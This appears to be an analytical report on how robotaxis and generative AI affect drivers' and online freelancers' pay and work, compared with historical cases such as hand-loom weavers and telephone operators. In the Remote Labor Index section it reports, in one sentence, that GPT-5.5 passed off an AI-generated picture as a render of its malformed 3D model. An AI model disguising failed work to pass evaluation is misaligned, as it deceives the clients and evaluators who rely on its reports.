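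In its announcement, Gridwise Analytics (2026) stressed that hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationally. But the declines were smaller than in the first report in all four cities that both reports cover. Quartz writes that Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025. If robotaxis were the main reason for falling pay, the declines should have grown as Waymo expanded.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The median fee platforms kept per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the five robotaxi cities but rose to $3.54 nationwide. In San Francisco it fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median passenger price stayed at $16.95. The lower San Francisco fee is around 10% of the passenger price, far below the platform shares that Consumer Reports and others have calculated, so it presumably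 leaves out insurance and taxes. For a driver making 60 trips a week, the San Francisco reduction comes to about $88 a week, though some of that money may have gone to costs other than drivers' pay.

Platforms also changed how they reward drivers. In robotaxi cities, the payments Gridwise classes as "incentives" fell from 41 to 18 cents a trip, while those it classes separately as bonuses rose from 50 cents to $1.43. Together the two rose by 70 cents a trip, so the incentive cuts in the first report may have looked worse for drivers than they were.

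San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years before, but they may have worked longer hours, and Solo's figures show pay recovering in nearly every large city in early 2026. Los Angeles drivers, by contrast, have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a Gridwise finding reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

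*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Atlanta's drivers' union describes lower pay, longer waits and fewer trips since Waymo's launch in June 2025. The union acknowledges it has no hard data, only complaints and screenshots from a group chat, and Gridwise found no fall in Atlanta's hourly pay in late 2025. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by August 2026. If rides there are as long as in California, that works out to between 10,000 and 20,000 rides a week, depending on whether the total includes empty miles. That many rides is enough to hurt drivers who work the same neighbourhoods, and a citywide average could easily miss the harm.

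### Why the comparisons don't isolate the cause

Gridwise cautions that its latest analysis cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on a local market. Robotaxi companies have mostly chosen large cities with mild winters, which could have diverged from the national average anyway because of layoffs, tourism or an influx of new drivers.

Quarterly averages, like hourly ones, shift when some drivers leave. Suppose five full-time drivers earn $8,000 a quarter each and five occasional drivers earn $2,000 each, an average of $5,000. If two of the occasional drivers quit because there are fewer trips, the average rises to $5,750. That is a 15% increase, close to San Francisco's 16%, though no driver earns more and two have lost their work. The average can also fall without any driver earning less, if experienced drivers leave and new ones replace them.

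Cheaper insurance in California is another complication, because it let platforms raise pay or hold down fares for reasons unrelated to Waymo. From January 2026, the state reduced the cover that platforms must buy against uninsured and underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. This doesn't explain why San Francisco and Los Angeles differ, since the same law covers both, or why fees fell in Atlanta and Austin. Nationwide, insurance costs per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to early 2026, according to Gridwise, but platform fees still rose.

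Robotaxis have about 15% of bookings in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, but drivers have fared differently in the two cities. This difference is the best reason to doubt that robotaxis reliably push pay down, since San Francisco's drivers are not doing badly, or that they reliably force platforms to treat drivers better, since the fee rate in Los Angeles was cut by only 3.3%.

Waymo's freeway pause offers a cleaner test of whether robotaxis take drivers' work, because passengers suddenly had to find another way to make long trips while nothing else about driving in those cities had changed. If robotaxis do take work, human drivers should have gained freeway trips in June and July 2026 and lost them again afterwards. Uber and Lyft have the records to check this. Waymo's expansion to new counties would allow a similar comparison between neighbourhoods just inside and just outside its service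 boundary.

### Whether platforms cut fees to compete with Waymo

Robotaxis might have raised drivers' pay in San Francisco by giving Uber and Lyft a serious rival. In the bargaining example, a rival selling cheaper rides lowered both the driver's pay and the platform's profit, but that example held the number of drivers fixed. Real drivers can stop logging in. If enough of them do, passengers wait longer for a car and more of them open the Waymo app, which could give Uber and Lyft a reason to pay drivers more.

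Short waits are one of Uber's main advantages over Waymo. Sacra puts a typical wait at about six minutes for ride-hailing and 15 to 20 minutes for Waymo, with a price difference of a few dollars. To keep six-minute pickups, a platform needs plenty of drivers nearby, so it has to pay them roughly what they could earn elsewhere. If competition also stops it from charging passengers more, any increase in driver pay must come out of its own fee. This matches what happened in San Francisco, where the median passenger price did not change in two years, the fee nearly halved and bonuses grew.

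The competition argument is plausible for San Francisco but unproven elsewhere. Los Angeles has a similar robotaxi share, but its fee rate barely fell. In Atlanta the fee rate fell from 18.4% to 13.1%, even though passengers there book Waymo through Uber, so Waymo competes only with Lyft. Lyft may have cut its fees and Uber followed, or the fall may be unrelated to robotaxis.

Even where drivers benefit from robotaxi competition, the benefit may not last. They benefit because the platform needs them to compete with a company that has robotaxis. Once the platform has enough robotaxis of its own, it can shorten waits without paying more drivers to be on the road. The Rideshare Guy lists Zoox, Wayve, Avride, Nuro, Motional and Waabi among Uber's partners and reports that Uber and Waymo will end their exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta by early 2028. More competition for Waymo would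 benefit passengers, but each partner also gives Uber another alternative to its drivers.

### The Wuhan study

Yu et al. provide the most direct estimate of how robotaxis affect drivers' income. They collected more than 200,000 daily observations of traditional taxi drivers in Wuhan and used difference-in-differences to estimate the short-run effect of Apollo Go's arrival. Drivers' average daily income fell by 10.9%, which the researchers attribute to lower demand for taxis. In a separate survey, drivers linked robotaxis to longer working hours, more stress, lower job satisfaction and looking for other work.

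If drivers did work longer, their hourly income fell by more than 10.9%. For example, a driver who used to work ten hours and now works eleven for 10.9% less money earns 19% less per hour. Many Chinese taxi drivers also pay a fixed fee to a taxi company, so if the study measures income before that fee, their take-home pay fell by an even larger percentage.

The size of the effect is surprising, however. Apollo Go had around 400 cars in Wuhan in 2024, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said they were 1% of the city's taxis, according to China Services Info. At its busiest, one of these cars made 20 trips in a day, the same as an ordinary taxi. If each robotaxi ride replaced one taxi trip and the losses were spread evenly, drivers should have lost about 1% of their trips. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate of 24,000 cab drivers in the city, which would still put the loss below 2%.

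A small fleet could have had a larger effect than its size suggests if the taxis in the study worked mainly in the districts where Apollo Go operated, or if its discounted fares forced other services to cut theirs, so that drivers earned less even on trips they kept. Alternatively, the comparison drivers might have followed a different trend, for instance if ride-hailing apps were taking passengers from taxis faster in the robotaxi districts. Difference-in-differences removes trends that both groups share, but a trend that affects only one group shows up as an effect of robotaxis.

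Apollo Go's 2026 shutdown can be used to test the result. If robotaxis lowered drivers' income, it should have risen when the cars disappeared from Wuhan in April and fallen again where they returned in August. If it didn't, something else probably caused much of the 10.9%. A recovery would be strong evidence for the result, because a technical fault, not a change in taxi demand, stopped the cars.

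### Do robotaxis create extra rides?

Customers may use ride-hailing more after trying a robotaxi. Shen, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation*, studied customers of an Asian ride-hailing platform who had requested a robotaxi and an ordinary car at the same time. They got whichever was available, so the researchers treat the assignment as close to random. Customers who got a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform afterwards than they would have otherwise. Their rides from requests that did not include robotaxis rose by 10.2%.

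Shen and colleagues conclude that robotaxis did not take demand from ordinary rides, which is good news for drivers on the platform they studied. But part of the platform's gain came from competitors, as customers who used several apps moved some of their business to it. These customers also used the platform less outside the areas with robotaxis. Customers who used only one platform also took more rides in robotaxi areas, which suggests that some of the demand was new.

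The 10.2% also leaves out requests for either kind of car, where a robotaxi is most likely to replace a driver. Suppose a customer who took 10 rides a week now takes 12.3. Human drivers provide 10.3 of those rides if robotaxis provide two, but only 8.3 if robotaxis provide four. The effect on drivers could therefore turn negative as the robotaxi fleet grows, even if customers keep responding in the same way.

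The American evidence is similar but weaker. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo's own app in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same cities who never did. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo users and 13.2% among the others. Over the same period, the Waymo users' total rides, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from an average of 22.8 per person to 25.3, while the others' fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

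If the Waymo customers' total had fallen in line with everyone else's, they would have taken about 20 rides. They took five more, so most of their Waymo rides may have been ones they would not otherwise have taken. But people chose when to try Waymo. Someone who has just sold a car or moved to the city centre will take more rides of every kind, and in this comparison that increase would look like an effect of Waymo. YipitData says that the results are associations and that these were unusually heavy riders. Its figures are good evidence that a typical new Waymo user does not abandon Uber, but they are not a reliable guide to how many rides drivers lose in total.

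Uber presents robotaxis as a small threat to its business so far. They account for less than 0.5% of its trips, according to The Rideshare Guy. That share is almost meaningless for a driver in San Francisco, because it covers cities worldwide that have no robotaxis and omits rides that Waymo sells through its own app. *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow* (Gunn, 2026) reports that the company planned to cut nearly 10% of its workforce, not counting drivers. Lyft has emphasised the new jobs that robotaxis bring to former drivers.

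Employment statistics for San Francisco can't settle the question either. Monthly payroll figures count only employees, so they don't fall when a self-employed driver stops driving, but they do rise when a company hires a mechanic to maintain robotaxis. Recorded transport employment could therefore rise even as drivers lost a large amount of work. Tax records include self-employed drivers, but they come out years later and don't show how many trips anyone made.

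### The jobs robotaxis create

People still have to charge, clean and inspect robotaxis. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Lyft-run Waymo depot in Nashville where some staff used to drive for ride-hailing apps. Chauncy Thompson checks tyre pressure, charges the cars and cleans them, and strongly prefers this work to driving, partly because the hours are consistent. Jonathan Baines, who drove for Lyft for more than a decade, misses talking to passengers but likes the depot work better and hopes it will lead to a career with autonomous vehicles. Lyft arranged these interviews, so it presumably chose people who were happy with the change.

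Lyft and Waymo planned a second Nashville depot for October 2026, with about 70 full-time workers, half of them former drivers. Waymo's 3,700 cars provide 500,000 rides a week, or about 135 each. If a full-time driver makes 70 trips a week, one robotaxi does the work of nearly two drivers. At that rate, the depot's 70 jobs would match the driving work it replaces only if it served about 36 cars, but its 80,000-square-foot building has room for well over 100. A fleet of 150 cars would make as many trips as about 290 full-time drivers. Even if half of those trips were new rather than taken from drivers, the 70 jobs would replace the work of about 145 drivers.

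Remote assistance needs even fewer people. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, the total was about 13,500 hours, equivalent to 26 people working full time, though Waymo needs more staff than that to cover nights and sudden peaks. If each ride took 20 minutes, passengers spent about 1.4 million hours in the cars, so remote helpers worked about one hour for every hundred that human drivers would have spent carrying passengers. These helpers also don't have to live in the city where the cars run, or even in the same country.

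Hubbard found that the rate of remote assistance stayed the same between the second and third quarters, at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. If that rate continues, the work will grow with the fleet's mileage. But the rate would have to rise implausibly high for remote assistance to employ as many people as driving does, and Waymo has a strong incentive to reduce it.

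## What generative AI has done to online freelancers

AI's effect on workers is easier to isolate for online freelancers than for drivers. ChatGPT came out almost everywhere on 30 November 2022, clients post their jobs publicly, and some kinds of work were much more exposed than others. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, chose which cities to enter and when, so their effect on drivers is hard to separate from other changes in those cities. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell within months of ChatGPT's release and was still falling in 2026.

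Freelance marketplaces also react to AI faster than ordinary employers do. As Brookings, an American think tank, explains, a normal job bundles many tasks, such as meetings and emails, so AI can take over some of them without replacing the employee. A freelance job is often a single task, and a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs without firing anyone.

### The first estimates

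Most studies of these marketplaces use difference-in-differences, as the Wuhan taxi study did. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 750 afterwards, while posts for work that ChatGPT can't do fall from 1,000 to 950. Without ChatGPT, writing posts would presumably have fallen to 950 too, so the estimated effect is the 21% drop from 950 to 750. The method can understate freelancers' losses, because writers who move into the comparison group's field make it harder for everyone there to find work.

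*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The data covered almost two million postings in 61 countries between July 2021 and July 2023, according to Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers*. A working paper by Demirci and colleagues also reports a 17% fall in postings for image creation after image generators arrived. The coding result is less certain than the others because technology companies were already cutting budgets in 2023.

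Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, proofreaders and copyeditors saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Designers and illustrators had nearly identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

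The 2% probably understates the lost work. Most freelancers in the data start no job in a given month, and Hui and colleagues used a transformation that can handle zeros but doesn't give true percentages when zeros are this common. In their more detailed results, which are easier to interpret, the chance of starting any job in a month fell by about 10%, and those who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these amount to a fall of about 14% in jobs started (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

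The largest early estimates come from narrower categories. *Winners and losers of generative AI*, by Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, sorted postings into 116 skill groups and classified each as substitutable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell 20–50% below its expected trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

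### Where demand stands now

The losses have since grown. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. All of the freelancers had won work in 2022, so they were already on the platform when ChatGPT arrived. Demand for those in translation, the most exposed field, fell 7.0% relative to unexposed fields over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and 9.6% over the last four quarters.

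These percentages are also too low for a typical freelancer, because Siddiq and Zhang added one to everyone's number of contracts before taking logarithms. For someone with one contract a quarter, their 7% drop is a loss of about 0.14 contracts, or 14%. The sample also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026, who may have lost the most.

Vollna, a data company, analysed over 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports these figures and adds that the whole market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. Nearly every category fell, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Clients may also have moved to other platforms or cut spending on outside help. Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts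 worth $500 or less.

Writing has done worse than the market as a whole. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, reports that content writing fell from about 1.8% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later. If the total number of posts fell 19.1% over the same year, content-writing posts fell by about 44%.

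Chin and colleagues also compared ChatGPT use with changes in demand across 63 categories between 2023 and 2025. Forty-three fitted simple substitution, meaning they were either relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or less common and gained share. Web development was an exception in the newer data. Its share of Upwork's posts fell by almost two percentage points in a year, more than any other category's, but it made up under 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Clients who build websites with AI may be using specialised coding tools instead. Mobile development gained slightly more share than web development lost, so some of the change could also come from similar projects being labelled differently.

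In 2025, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* concluded that language work was more vulnerable to replacement by AI, while technical work benefited. This fairly summarized the early studies, but the declines in web development and IT make it doubtful that routine technical work still benefits.

The new work AI creates mostly offers more hours rather than much better rates. Compared with other posts in the same category and month, AI-related posts have 52% higher fixed-price budgets, and hourly contracts involve 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but posted hourly rates are only about 1.5% higher. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cites Upwork's own research, which found a much larger gap, with freelancers in AI earning over 40% more an hour, but an Upwork researcher told Axios that the extra money typically went to people already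 experienced in their field. Prices are also falling for some of the new work. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13%.

Companies' spending records suggest that AI costs less than the freelance work it replaces. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked firms that had bought freelance work in early 2022, using data from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works. Three years later, more than half spent nothing on freelance marketplaces. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent an extra $0.03 on OpenAI and Anthropic for every $1 they cut from the marketplaces, while a group that had relied on them less spent an extra $0.30.

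The three-cent figure is probably too low. Some firms that hired heavily in early 2022 must have had one-off projects, and their spending would have fallen even without AI. Stevens notes that the most exposed firms were already spending unusually large amounts in late 2021. The data also leave out AI from Google and Microsoft, as well as the time employees spend using AI tools.

### How many whole projects AI can finish

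Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests whether AI agents can complete entire freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from experienced Upwork freelancers, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

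When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was still the highest score on 7 September 2026 (Yanakiev, 2026), but the top score rose sixfold in under a year, so this figure may already be out of date.

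Failed attempts make AI more expensive to use. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and produced acceptable work on 15.8% of them, so a client who tried projects at random could spend as much as $950 for each acceptable result ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with the $633 that the freelancers charged on average. Someone also has to check the work. An automated judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated picture instead of a render of its malformed 3D model.

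Demand for writing fell so far even though agents failed almost every project in 2025, partly because the index includes a lot of 3D design, architecture and video, where AI has been weaker than at writing. The index's standard is also higher than that of many clients. A shop owner who needs 20 product descriptions may accept a chatbot's version and fix the mistakes herself, even if a professional would have written better ones. The 15.8% is therefore not an upper limit on how much work freelancers can lose.

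A high score wouldn't mean that whole professions had disappeared, either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and working out what a client wants can be a large part of a designer's job.

### Who lost most, and what they did next

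Hui and colleagues found no sign that experience or a good reputation protected freelancers, whether measured by past earnings, past jobs, success rates, hourly rates or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Top freelancers may even have lost more than others, although many of those results were not statistically significant. These freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much, which could have made a cheap substitute especially attractive to their clients.

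Siddiq and Zhang found stronger evidence of this in the later data. They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win from their profile, ratings and hourly rate. In the most exposed fields, qualifications and ratings came to matter less. Over the last four quarters, the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank by about 10% more in these fields than in unexposed ones, and demand shifted towards cheaper workers. A strong reputation used to make freelancers hard to replace, so they are losing bargaining power as well as work.

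The jobs that beginners would start with are disappearing. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, then dropped another 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Siddiq and Zhang's sample can't show how this affects newcomers, because everyone in it already had work in 2022.

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs after ChatGPT was released. Where demand fell, they changed fields or withdrew from the platform, and where more freelancers arrived, they bid on lower-value jobs. The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that the more exposed freelancers moved towards higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields, probably because they had more to give up. Freelancers who bid on better contracts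 may not have won them, however, and none of these studies follows people after they leave the platform.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. Web development has since lost more Upwork job posts than writing has, so freelancers who moved into it may have had to move again.

Many stayed and used AI themselves. On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, 76% of freelancers now use AI tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, calls their situation an "adoption bind", because they depend on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues, plausibly but without measuring the effect, that relying on AI can also stop freelancers from learning new skills properly while the market pays less for their old ones.

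### How freelancers compare with drivers

| | Online freelancers | Ride-hailing drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of the shock** | Writing and coding posts fell 21% in eight months | Robotaxis provide roughly 13% of Bay Area rides and none in most cities |
| **Cost of the machine** | $0.03 to $0.30 of AI spending for each $1 cut, by Stevens's estimates | A Waymo ride costs about $2.20 more than an Uber |
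| **Permits** | Rarely needed | Needed before robotaxis can carry the public in California, China and Britain |
| **Other work on the same platform** | Dozens of fields, most requiring new skills | Mainly delivery, with little retraining |

The speeds differ largely because a language model can serve a new client without anyone building anything nearby. To carry more passengers, Waymo needs more cars, places to charge them and people to clean them. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run" (*The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse*, The Irish Times, 2026), but freelance writers had no such warning period.

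Robotaxis' higher prices also give drivers some protection that freelancers don't have, because a driver can still compete with Waymo on price. A translator who charges $100 can't match a tool that costs a few dollars, even by halving her rate. She can compete only by offering something the tool doesn't.

Requiring permits for AI systems can delay workers' displacement, or even bring work back. When China suspended robotaxi permits in 2026, Wuhan's drivers had months without competition from robotaxis. China also vets chatbots before their public release, but in most countries clients can write advertisements with chatbots that no regulator has approved. Licensing may still protect some screen-based work. Contract law and immigration law were among the categories that gained the most share on Upwork in the year to mid-2026, though demand for that work could have risen for other reasons.

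Freelancers have more fields to switch to than drivers do, but AI can do much of that work too. The same model can write articles, write code and analyse spreadsheets, and one update can improve it at all three. A driver who switches to delivering meals competes with a different machine, which has to find the right door and climb the stairs. Waymo has shown that physical work can also be automated, but companies have to do it one task and one city at a time. Screen-based work can disappear faster, although automating it has also created more new work so far. Demand for chatbot builders nearly tripled, while a robotaxi depot needs far fewer people than the driving it replaces.

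## What happened to workers when earlier occupations collapsed

Robotaxis and language models are too new for us to know where the people they displace will be working in ten years. Economists and historians have followed workers in older occupations for that long, and the outcomes range from mild to disastrous. Swedish workers whose occupations shrank after 1985 lost a few per cent of their career earnings. British hand-loom weavers lost more than half their weekly pay in 14 years, and most kept weaving.

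An occupation collapses when demand for its work falls so far that many workers have to leave or accept much lower pay. Falling employment alone is a poor test, because weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still growing. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser test that counts any fall in employment of at least 25%, even a slow one.

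The collapse of an occupation can hurt three groups. Incumbents lose their jobs and often the value of skills that no other employer wants. Would-be entrants lose jobs they would have taken a few years later, but they can still train for something else. The local community suffers when displaced workers spend less in its shops and compete with their neighbours for the remaining jobs. Most studies measure only one of these losses, so a finding that automation "did not reduce employment" may hold for entrants but not for incumbents.

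### Hand-loom weavers

In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, and merchants needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. The weavers worked at home and were paid by the piece. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compile the surviving figures on what happened to them as factories installed power looms.

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
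|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-loom weavers** | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| **Weavers' weekly pay, in old pence** | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| **Power looms** | Very few | 14,150 | About 100,000 |

In 1806 a cotton factory worker made 121 pence a week, and a weaver earned about twice as much. By 1820 the factory worker made 124 pence and the weaver 20% less. (Acemoglu and Johnson write that the weaver earned "more than 25 percent less", but 25% is how much more the factory worker earned.) After inflation, weavers' pay had fallen by about three quarters from its peak around 1800.

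Weavers also worked longer for less. In the good years they reportedly worked four days a week for 40 shillings, or 480 pence. By the 1830s people described them as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Weekly pay of 75 pence for 90 hours of work comes to less than a penny an hour. The extra hours put more cloth on the market, which probably pushed piece rates down further.

Most weavers stayed because they had few other options. Factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and they preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Machines had already taken over most spinning, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so newcomers kept arriving. It also let families work together at home and choose their own hours. The historian E.P. Thompson wrote that a weaver who entered a mill fell in status from "a self-motivated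 man" to a servant.

The historian David Landes emphasized the weavers' stubborn attachment to their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but think the lack of other work mattered more. They are probably right about the years before 1820, when there were more than 20 hand-loom weavers for every factory weaving job. The weavers' desire for independence may explain more of what happened later, once the mills hired in large numbers.

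Power looms are less clearly the cause of the first part of the fall in pay. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the looms of this period ran at about the speed of a good hand weaver. If factories ran them 13 hours a day, six days a week, while hand weavers worked nine and a half hours a day for five, 14,150 looms did the work of roughly 23,000 weavers, a tenth of the number then weaving by hand. The number of hand weavers had more than doubled since 1788. This inflow probably caused much of the early fall, with machines becoming the main cause in the 1820s. The causes are similarly hard to separate for British Uber drivers, whose hourly pay fell after Uber changed its pricing, but also as new drivers joined.

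Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from the weavers' experience that automation raises wages only if it creates new tasks for workers or leads other industries to hire them, and that even then workers need some power to claim a share of the gains. Mechanised spinning had created a huge demand for weavers, but no comparable demand for workers followed the power loom. Weavers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one in ten British men could vote.

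Economic historians agree that weavers' pay collapsed, but dispute how far this experience extended beyond weaving. Gregory Clark takes a more favourable view of British wages in general than Acemoglu and Johnson do, and so do Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda. Estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1770 and 1833 run from 8% to 40%, depending on the wage and price records used. Even a 40% rise is only about half a per cent a year, over a period long enough to contain a weaver's whole working life.

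Historians also disagree about whether mechanised spinning caused as little hardship as this comparison implies. J.L. and Barbara Hammond wrote that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners. Allen describes widespread unemployment among women who had spun at home, which left farm labourers' families dependent on one inadequate wage. Both accounts could be accurate, since a household in Lancashire could take up weaving more easily than one in a Cotswold village.

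### Whether low pay slows the machines

Allen argues that weavers' high pay helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the working day, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because hand weaving had become so expensive. Factories also worked longer hours, paid women less than hand weavers earned, and used a new yarn-preparing machine that let one worker mind two looms.

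Allen then calculated that, at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a loom had to make 38 passes a minute to earn investors a 15% return. Horrocks had achieved close to that speed. If weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and a loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute just to break even. Inventors would have had to spend much more before they had anything to sell.

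If high pay speeds up automation, very low pay should slow it down. Allen's evidence comes from Ulster, where people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s although power looms needed only minor changes to weave it. Hiring a weaver there cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose, and mills began installing power looms in the 1850s. The Famine changed much else in Ireland, but a linen merchant writing in 1862 also attributed the change to higher wages.

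Low pay could protect drivers in the same way from being replaced by their own platform, but it may not protect them from a rival's robotaxis. In the earlier bargaining example, the platform had no reason to replace an $11 driver with a $14 robotaxi. A rival such as Waymo compares its $14 cost with the $20 fare, so cutting drivers' pay doesn't protect them from Waymo unless the platform also lowers fares.

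Any protection that low pay gives workers is also temporary if the machine keeps improving. Lancashire weavers' pay fell very low, but power looms reached about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. Low local pay is also less likely to prevent the invention of robotaxis than that of the loom, because companies have already developed robotaxis for the richest markets. Drivers in poorer cities may gain some years before robotaxis arrive, but they will spend those years on low pay.

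### Telephone operators in the United States

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2% of working American women did this job in 1920, and most of them were young. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then installed mechanical switches one city at a time. Each changeover took minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Nationwide, though, dial telephones made up only 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the company did not finish the conversion until 1978.

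Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare similar places with and without the machines. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. The researchers collected the switch dates from company archives and local newspapers, then compared 261 small and medium-sized cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They adjusted for population because AT&T generally automated larger cities first.

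Following the operators themselves was harder, because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and background who had been working in other jobs.

| Group | Outcome | Effect of the switch to dial |
|---|---|---|
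| **Operators of all ages** | Still a telephone company operator a decade later | 8 percentage points less likely |
| **Operators over 25** | Working at all a decade later | About 7 points less likely |
| **Operators who were still working** | In a lower-paid occupation than before | About 10 points more likely |
| **Later cohorts, aged 16 to 25** | Working | No detectable change |

The first effect looks small because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Up to 40% quit each year, and many women stopped paid work after marrying. The switch reduced the number who stayed by about a third. Older operators, who were more likely to have made a career of it, did worst. For every two women over 25 who lost the job because of the switch, roughly one was no longer working at the next census.

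Operators who kept working ended up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have held. This estimate is based on each occupation's usual pay, so it doesn't include pay cuts within an occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

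Young women who reached working age after the switch mostly found other work. Operator jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points as a share of young women's employment, while secretarial and typing jobs rose by 0.5 points and restaurant jobs by 0.8. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to become waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

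The finding that employment did not change rests on an estimate too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, although the growth in other work makes that unlikely. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also did worse.

### Declining occupations in Sweden

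Edin and colleagues studied slower declines, using records that cover the whole Swedish population. They took workers aged 25 to 36 in 1985 and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They used American data to identify declining occupations, partly because the Swedish categories were too broad to separate typists, whose numbers fell, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 were in an occupation that later declined, such as typist, office telephone operator, machine fitter or seamstress.

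Workers in these occupations earned 2% to 5% less over the 28 years than similar people in other occupations, a loss equal to between one and just over two years of their starting pay. They also lost between two and six months of employment. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment.

By 2013 only 29% of the whole sample were still in the occupation they had held in 1985, and occupational decline reduced the chance of staying by between 4.5 and 11 percentage points. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth. Somewhat older workers, whom Edin and colleagues studied separately, retired slightly earlier. The annual losses were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

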